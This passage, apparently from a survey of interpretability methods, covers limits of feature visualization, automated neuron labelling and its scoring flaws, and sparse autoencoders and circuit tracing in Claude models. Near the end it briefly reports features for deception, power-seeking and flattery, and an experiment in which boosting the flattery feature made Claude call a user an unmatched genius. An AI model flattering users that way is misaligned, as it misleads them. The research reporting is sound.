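According to the theorem, no method of predicting a unit's activations from its visualization can guarantee a worst-case error below half the activation range. For any unit *f* and any such method, another unit *f′* has an identical visualization and a worst-case error at least that large. This is true even if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its response only rises as the pixels get brighter. A second theorem shows that we can't reliably predict even whether a new image's activation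 will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two units that each take two pixels as input illustrate this. The first computes 0.99*x*₁ + 0.01(1 − *x*₂), so it responds almost entirely to a bright first pixel. The second computes 0.01*x*₁ + 0.99(1 − *x*₂), so it responds almost entirely to a dark second pixel. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But for an image with two bright pixels, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01. As with the lawn mower and the grass, even a perfect visualization doesn't show which pixel matters.

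The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions, for example if the unit's response is a linear function of a single number or is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next.

The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't contradict the human tests, in which people did better than chance, because a reader's guesses may suit the units that training produces. Nobody knows how often they do. Geirhos and colleagues add that the theorem extends to the photographs that excite a unit most, so these have no guarantee either, even though they did best in the human tests. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. That seems right. For example, the pictures suggested that the video network ignored the order of the frames, and shuffling a real video confirmed it.

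### Newer images, brains and text

Researchers still use hand-written tools as well as learned ones. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an image network. It penalizes large pixel values and total variation and applies random transformations, much as methods did ten years earlier. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses fixed frequency magnitudes to visualize the combined activity of several units that contributed to a decision.

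Other methods use a newer kind of image generator, the diffusion model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes two from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw an image that excites the unit. The paper argues that this approach loses information, especially for units inside the network, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid the loss. Like critics in 2017, it also objects that hand-written penalties may introduce outside biases.

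Activation maximization has also returned to neuroscience, and Geirhos and colleagues cite three such studies from 2019. Experimenters can't compute a gradient through a living cell, but they can search by trial and error, using the cell's measured responses, or train a model to predict those responses and follow the model's gradient. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) took the second approach with human brain scans. They used linear regression to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue containing many neurons, from the activations of the image network Inception V3. They then generated images that maximized the predicted response. These images depend on the regression as well as the brain, so they can be misleading if the regression predicts poorly.

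This method is harder to apply to language models because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Researchers can still compute a gradient for each token's vector and use it to shortlist replacements. They then run the model on each candidate and keep the one that raises the unit's activation most. Without further constraints, this tends to produce gibberish. Penalizing improbable text makes the result more readable, but some of the wording may then be due to the penalty rather than the unit.

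## Language models that write labels for neurons

Researchers have automated the task of describing what a unit's preferred inputs have in common. Early methods picked each label from a fixed list, and later ones had a language model write it.

### Picking a label from a list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled units in image networks by checking where in an image each one responds. They used a collection of images with detailed labels, mostly down to single pixels, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. These units apply the same detector at every position, so each produces a map of responses. Bau and colleagues kept only the regions with the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses and compared them with the regions that showed each concept:

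overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 10,000 pixels across the whole collection, lamps cover 30,000, and 8,000 pixels belong to both. The score for "lamp" is 8,000 / (10,000 + 30,000 − 8,000) = 0.25. If tables cover 60,000 pixels and share 2,000 with the unit, the score for "table" is about 0.03. Bau and colleagues labelled a unit with its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04, so this unit gets the label "lamp".

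This threshold is low enough that the unit in this example would still count as a lamp detector if only 1,600 of its 10,000 active pixels fell on lamps. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units meet the threshold, even in the network that did best, and that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

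Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that excited each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because the list had few words for simple visual patterns. A label could also name something that often appears with what the unit detects. For one unit the method chose "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

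One of their experiments supports the idea of labelling single units. They randomly rotated the space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which changes the units but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so AlexNet's own units match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

### Explain, simulate, score

A language model can write a label that nobody thought to put on a list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The procedure has three steps:

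1. **Explain.** They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and found the five on which the neuron reached its highest activations. GPT-4 read these five excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and wrote a short label such as "days of the week".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received only the label and some excerpts without their activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
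3. **Score.** The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a* over all the tokens:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² )

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly as the activations do, and 0 means that they are no help. Here are three possible labels for an imaginary neuron, tested on a single six-word sentence:

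| | We | flew | to | Paris | in | May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "cities and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "capitalised words" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.65 |

For "names of cities", the numerator is 60 and the two sums in the denominator are 56 and 83.3, so *r* = 60 / √(56 × 83.3) = 0.88. This label does not cover the neuron's response to "May" but scores well because the correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations.

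OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons "are not very interesting". Scores also fell with depth. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the 1,000 best labels belonged to neurons in the first few of the 48 layers. By layer 10 the average score was 0.147, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024).

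A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or that the neuron has no simple one. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, criticise label-based scores in general for this ambiguity. For GPT-2 XL, both explanations seem partly right. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, so bad labels account for some of the low scores. But Bills and colleagues also adjusted a direction in layer 10 to match the predictions from its label, relabelled it and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. The procedure optimises the score it reports, but the size of the gain still suggests that single neurons were often the wrong thing to label. Researchers now use similar methods to label the features that sparse autoencoders find.

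Changing the prompt made less difference. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer plain text with a list of the tokens that excited the neuron, instead of a number after every token. This raised the average score of labels from the weaker GPT-3.5 on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

### Testing the best labels

GPT-4 wrote each label from the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that activated the neuron most strongly, so it saw only the top of the neuron's range. The scoring had a similar bias, since it used five excerpts with very strong activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore gave the best labels a harder test. For each of 300 neurons, taken from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the researchers built two sets of sentences.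 For one set, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. For the other, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label.

Only 64% of the text that matched a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated a neuron matched its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict better results (the correlation was −0.1). The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response. Still, a label that matches only half of what activates a neuron is a poor basis for decisions about the model.

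Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but its score will drop only if "2001" appears in the scoring excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

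Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. They picked neurons in three ways: by the scores of labels that mentioned the concept, at random, and by how well the neurons' activations matched the relevant words in the test sentences.

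On most tasks, the neurons picked by label had no more effect than random ones. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. The neurons picked by their activations had much larger effects, so the test could detect neurons that matter, but choosing neurons by label mostly missed them. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed the answer on its own, which is another reason to doubt that neurons are the right thing to label.

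Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

### What a neuron does to the output

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate label in both cases.

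Bills and colleagues did have a test that involved the output. While GPT-2 XL runs, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from its label, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed (*D*_label). They then did the same with the neuron's average activation (*D*_average):

ablation score = 1 − *D*_label / *D*_average

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the neuron's average activation score 0. This test took a lot of computation and its results roughly agreed with the correlation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation. The test shows whether a label predicts the activations well enough to preserve the model's behavior, but it doesn't produce a label for what the neuron does.

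Output-based methods try to label a neuron by its effect on the model's output. A researcher raises the neuron's activation and records which next words become more likely. For the full-stop neuron, the resulting label might be "makes a capital letter more likely". The researcher can check the label by steering the model with the neuron and seeing whether the text changes as predicted. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* scores features in a similar way, by how interpretable the effects of changing them are. Scoring by intervention is sensible but still uncommon. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list 11 studies that scored labels by simulation and only three that used intervention or steering.

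### Agents that run experiments

An explainer that only reads a fixed set of examples can't test its own guess. If every photograph shows a lawn mower on grass, the examples don't reveal whether the unit detects the mower or the grass. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent of 2024, lets a language model run experiments to find out. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and keep a log of results. It could remove the grass from a photograph, check whether the activation falls, and revise its label.

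MAIA's developers compared its labels with labels from people and from MILAN, an older method that writes a description in one step. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should excite the unit and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then read each label and picked, from the unit's 42 prompts, the seven most likely to excite the unit and the seven least likely. A good label should produce a large gap between the average activations of the two groups, but a label that is too narrow can easily produce one too. For example, images chosen to fit "poodles" will excite a unit that responds to all dogs. On artificial units with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

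MAIA did much worse in a test that covered the whole range of a unit's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues reported the test in a June 2025 study, which they later expanded as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). They took 100 random neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and labelled each neuron with five methods. Paid raters saw a label and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that fitted the label. Each label's score was the correlation between the raters' selections and the neuron's activations over a set of 50,000 images.

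Having three people rate all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 for each label. The researchers instead showed raters 180 images per label. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to favour images that seemed most informative, then reweighted the answers to correct for that choice. Raters made mistakes about 23% of the time, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each image was to fit the label, given its three ratings. One version of this step used SigLIP's estimate as a starting point. Evaluating all 1,000 labels cost $2,160.

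These are the average correlations over the two networks, from the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*:

| Method | How it chooses a label | Starting from the same guess for every image | Starting from SigLIP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the full range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts with an image–text model | 0.098 | 0.146 |
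| INVERT | Searches the dataset's own category names | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the most exciting images | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | An agent runs experiments | 0.072 | 0.112 |

The two methods that use a language model to write free-form labels did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers think this is because these labels vary more in quality and are often too specific, fitting the images that excite a neuron most but missing those that excite it weakly.

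Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than it looks in the last column. The version tested here learned its labels from SigLIP, so using SigLIP to interpret the ratings may favour it. When SigLIP was not used to interpret them, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network. The finding that every method scored badly is more reliable, but it covers only neurons in late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, where the strongest examples may be more representative.

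Newer agents address some of these faults. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes one, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that samples examples from the whole range of activations, looks for similar text that doesn't activate the feature, checks which output tokens the feature promotes, and uses the feature to steer the model. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which keeps several competing labels at once. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the label on seven measures, and proposes revisions aimed at the measures where the label scores worst. The original label for one feature in a Gemma 2 model was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that the feature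 responded to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each comparison included up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time, so the win rates alone are little evidence that revision helps. A fairer test would compare the original with a single final label on fresh prompts.

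### Scoring well without reading the label

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, so researchers have largely moved to tests that take less computation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes two. In detection, a language model is given a label and some excerpts and picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

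Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could do on such tests while ignoring the label. The main case was fuzzing data for 500 features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores. In excerpts that activate a feature, the program behind these tests marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In the other excerpts, it marks random tokens, and their number is based on the average count of active tokens in the activating excerpts. Because that count includes weakly active tokens that fall below the 30% threshold, the other excerpts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

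For a feature labelled "names of cities", the program might mark only "Paris" in a correctly marked excerpt and three random words in each incorrectly marked one. A grader can then answer "no" whenever it counts three marks, without knowing the label. Chen supplied the number of marks to look for, and this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had graded these labels reached 0.838. A version of the rule that inferred the number from the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

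Chen found a different cue in the data from Bills and colleagues. For each neuron, the file lists the five excerpts with the strongest activations before the random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160. GPT-4 had no access to this order, so it could not have used the cue. But the result shows that a predictor can reach a correlation of 0.227 by separating excerpts that strongly activate a neuron from random ones, without identifying which words in them matter.

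A fuzzing score of 0.84 is therefore not good evidence for a label on its own, since a rule that ignores the label can do better. The graders did not necessarily use such a rule, however. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that right and wrong excerpts had matching marks. The counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, the one original grader Chen could rerun, changed by only 0.001.

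Labels can also help a model predict activations in a cleaner test. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the token with the strongest activation could be anywhere, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 when Jev had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Chen recommends that researchers publish every score next to the best score a rule can get without the label, and check that shuffled labels do no better than that rule.

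It is less clear whether the cues have distorted published comparisons between features or labelling methods. Chen tested this by ranking 49 features on both the old and the new excerpts, and found no evidence that the cues had changed the order. But when Chen planted a cue in the data to check the test, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials.

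## Millions of features from sparse autoencoders

If single neurons are often the wrong thing to label, researchers need to find the directions that carry features, without knowing beforehand what each one means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning a large dictionary of directions from the network's activations alone.

### How a dictionary separates mixed features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up dictionary directions *d*, each at its own strength:

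*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the encoder's vectors *e*, the directions *d* and the offsets *b* and *c* to minimise this loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The squared difference penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The sum includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every *f*ᵢ smaller and every *d*ᵢ proportionally longer.

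Suppose a layer has only two units but represents cats, cars and trains, along three directions 120 degrees apart: (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). An SAE whose encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no offsets, gives these strengths:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Cats" | "Cars" | "Trains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
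| Train | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 has the same value for a cat and a car, so it looks polysemantic on its own. The SAE separates them because the cat's activation has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the others, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When a cat and a car appear together, the SAE detects the right features at half their strength. When all three appear, their activations cancel out and the SAE detects none of them. The method therefore depends on most features being absent most of the time, just as superposition does.

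The example also shows why the loss needs a sparsity penalty. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 rebuild the cat's activation as exactly as 1, 0 and 0. The first set totals 2.5 and the second totals 1, so the penalty favours the second, which uses only one direction.

But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features that are present. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and an estimated strength of *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the SAE's estimate is 0.9. Several later designs avoid this "shrinkage". A TopK SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each activation.

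### A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear at first whether SAEs would work on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team's previous study had covered a transformer with a single layer. This time they took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained dictionaries of three sizes:

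| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary worked. The rest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% missing from the dictionaries.

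Many of the features were abstract. One responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were easy to interpret and took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated each one. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well each text fitted the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Text that activated the features strongly fitted the labels well, but text that activated them weakly often did not. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. In a fairer test, they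 picked 100 features and 100 MLP neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each and used it to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for the features.

These tests show whether the text that activates a feature fits its label, but not whether all text that fits the label activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues found the second question much harder to test and did only a basic check. They ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in various languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation each time.

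### Turning features up and switching them off

They also steered the model by fixing features at chosen strengths as it ran. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, Claude treated a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as if it added them, and answered 3. Raising the programming-error feature made the model produce an error message for correct code, and setting it far below zero made the model ignore a real bug.

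The researchers had labelled these features only from the text that activates them, so the matching effects are good evidence for the labels. But no ordinary text pushes a feature to ten times its maximum. The experiments show that a direction *can* drive the output, but they give less evidence about its role at normal strength.

Switching features off is more informative here than listing the most active ones. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features that most boosted the right answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, so a list of the most active features would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues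 call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

The dictionaries also contained features for deception, power-seeking and flattery. When the researchers turned up the flattery feature and a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Claude called the user an unmatched genius. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of such features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, and whether the feature is a safety concern depends on when it becomes active.

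### What the dictionary left out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared often in text were much more likely to have a feature. For example, common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements did not. As a rough rule, a dictionary with *N* working features was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared about once in *N* tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

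A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, the features "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude took.

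Larger dictionaries also split features that smaller ones had found. The San Francisco feature split into eleven narrower ones, and the method does not determine which level of detail is right. Splitting can be useful, as when a feature for "bank" separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but Barez and colleagues note that it can also produce features that merely detect one word.

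In a related fault called feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. A feature for "starts with S" may not respond to the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. Readers can't tell this from the label alone, but researchers can find the missed inputs by training a probe for the same property and looking for inputs that activate the probe but not the feature.

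### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace these connections in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

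Tracing features through an MLP is difficult because the MLP's output is a nonlinear function of its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the MLPs with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activation it reads, whereas a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

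*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁→ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂→ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ→ₗ *a*ₗ

Here *a*₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and *D*₁→ₗ holds the directions that those features add at layer *l*. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

When the MLPs are replaced and attention is held fixed, as described below, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a connection weight. In a made-up example, the "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "Texas", so it contributes 2. The "state" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.5, and the total input to "Texas" is 2.5. A program calculates all such contributions for a prompt, removes the unimportant ones and draws the rest as an attribution graph. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

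The graph for the Dallas prompt showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

But the graph describes the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts, though they had excluded easy cases, where the original was at least 80% confident. To analyse a particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add terms that correct the replacement's errors. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, but they acknowledge that the two models could still get there by different mechanisms. Because they copy the attention patterns, the graph also can't explain why the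 model moved information from one word to another.

The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

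The swap is the best evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. Some of the effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects, though not the final answer, will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

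The Dallas result doesn't seem specific to Claude. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* uses these prompts to test a program that automatically groups and describes the features in a graph, a job people had done by hand.

### Different runs, different features

If an SAE discovers the features a network really has, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features as closely as possible and counted a match as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones).

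Separate training runs shared only 42% of their features in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. Even among nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words.

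It's hard to say what this implies for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They used the older sparsity penalty, which gave more consistent features than TopK in Paulo and Belrose's tests. But they were much larger than the dictionaries in those tests, where larger dictionaries gave less consistent features.

More reassuringly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They argue that these unstable features still reflect something real. If a network uses a whole plane for some property, each run may find the same plane but divide it along different directions. This supports treating the plane as real, but not the claim that any particular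 direction in it is one of the model's own units.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled the features and then used those labels in the fuzzing test. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained networks. The scores fell almost to chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

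Particular words are rare in text, and a random network may preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find a feature for "Tuesday". But in trained networks, features in later layers depended less and less on single tokens, while in random networks they remained tied to one or a few tokens. So a good label score shows that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but not that the network learned anything. Abstract features, such as the one for programming errors, are better evidence of learning.

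In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 features present at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

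They also trained SAEs on real language models while fixing some parts at random values, or keeping them close to a random start. These are the scores they highlight, where higher is better:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
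| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these baselines is only partly random. It lets training move each dictionary direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or higher. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with one it was originally perpendicular to. The results show that the usual tests can barely detect what full training adds, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

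### Dictionaries or probes

Several studies from 2025 found that simple probes matched or beat SAEs on practical tasks. Korznikov et al. cite negative results including those of Kantamneni et al., Smith et al. and Wu et al. Absorption may partly explain this. A probe trained to detect words starting with S learns from every example, including "short", but SAE training doesn't reward keeping that property in one feature.

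Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite in a few cases. They built probe directions by subtracting one set of activations from another, using the same handful of examples they had used to find their features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. But a direction calculated from so few examples is a weak baseline, and they acknowledged that the features' advantage might not matter in practice.

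Templeton and colleagues' better argument is that a probe requires someone to choose the concept first. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two approaches: breaking a network into parts and asking what each part does, or starting with a concept and looking for a matching part. Templeton and colleagues point to Othello-GPT, where researchers first looked for black and white discs, but the network represented "mine" and "yours". Training an SAE wouldn't have required that assumption. An SAE also has to be trained only once, and one or a few prompts may then be enough to find a relevant feature, while every new probe needs its own examples.

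Researchers now commonly recommend SAEs for exploring what a model might represent, and probes or other supervised methods once the concept is known. Barez and colleagues (2026) take this position. They also advise treating an SAE's dictionary as one workable approximation among several, and confirming any important feature with an intervention.

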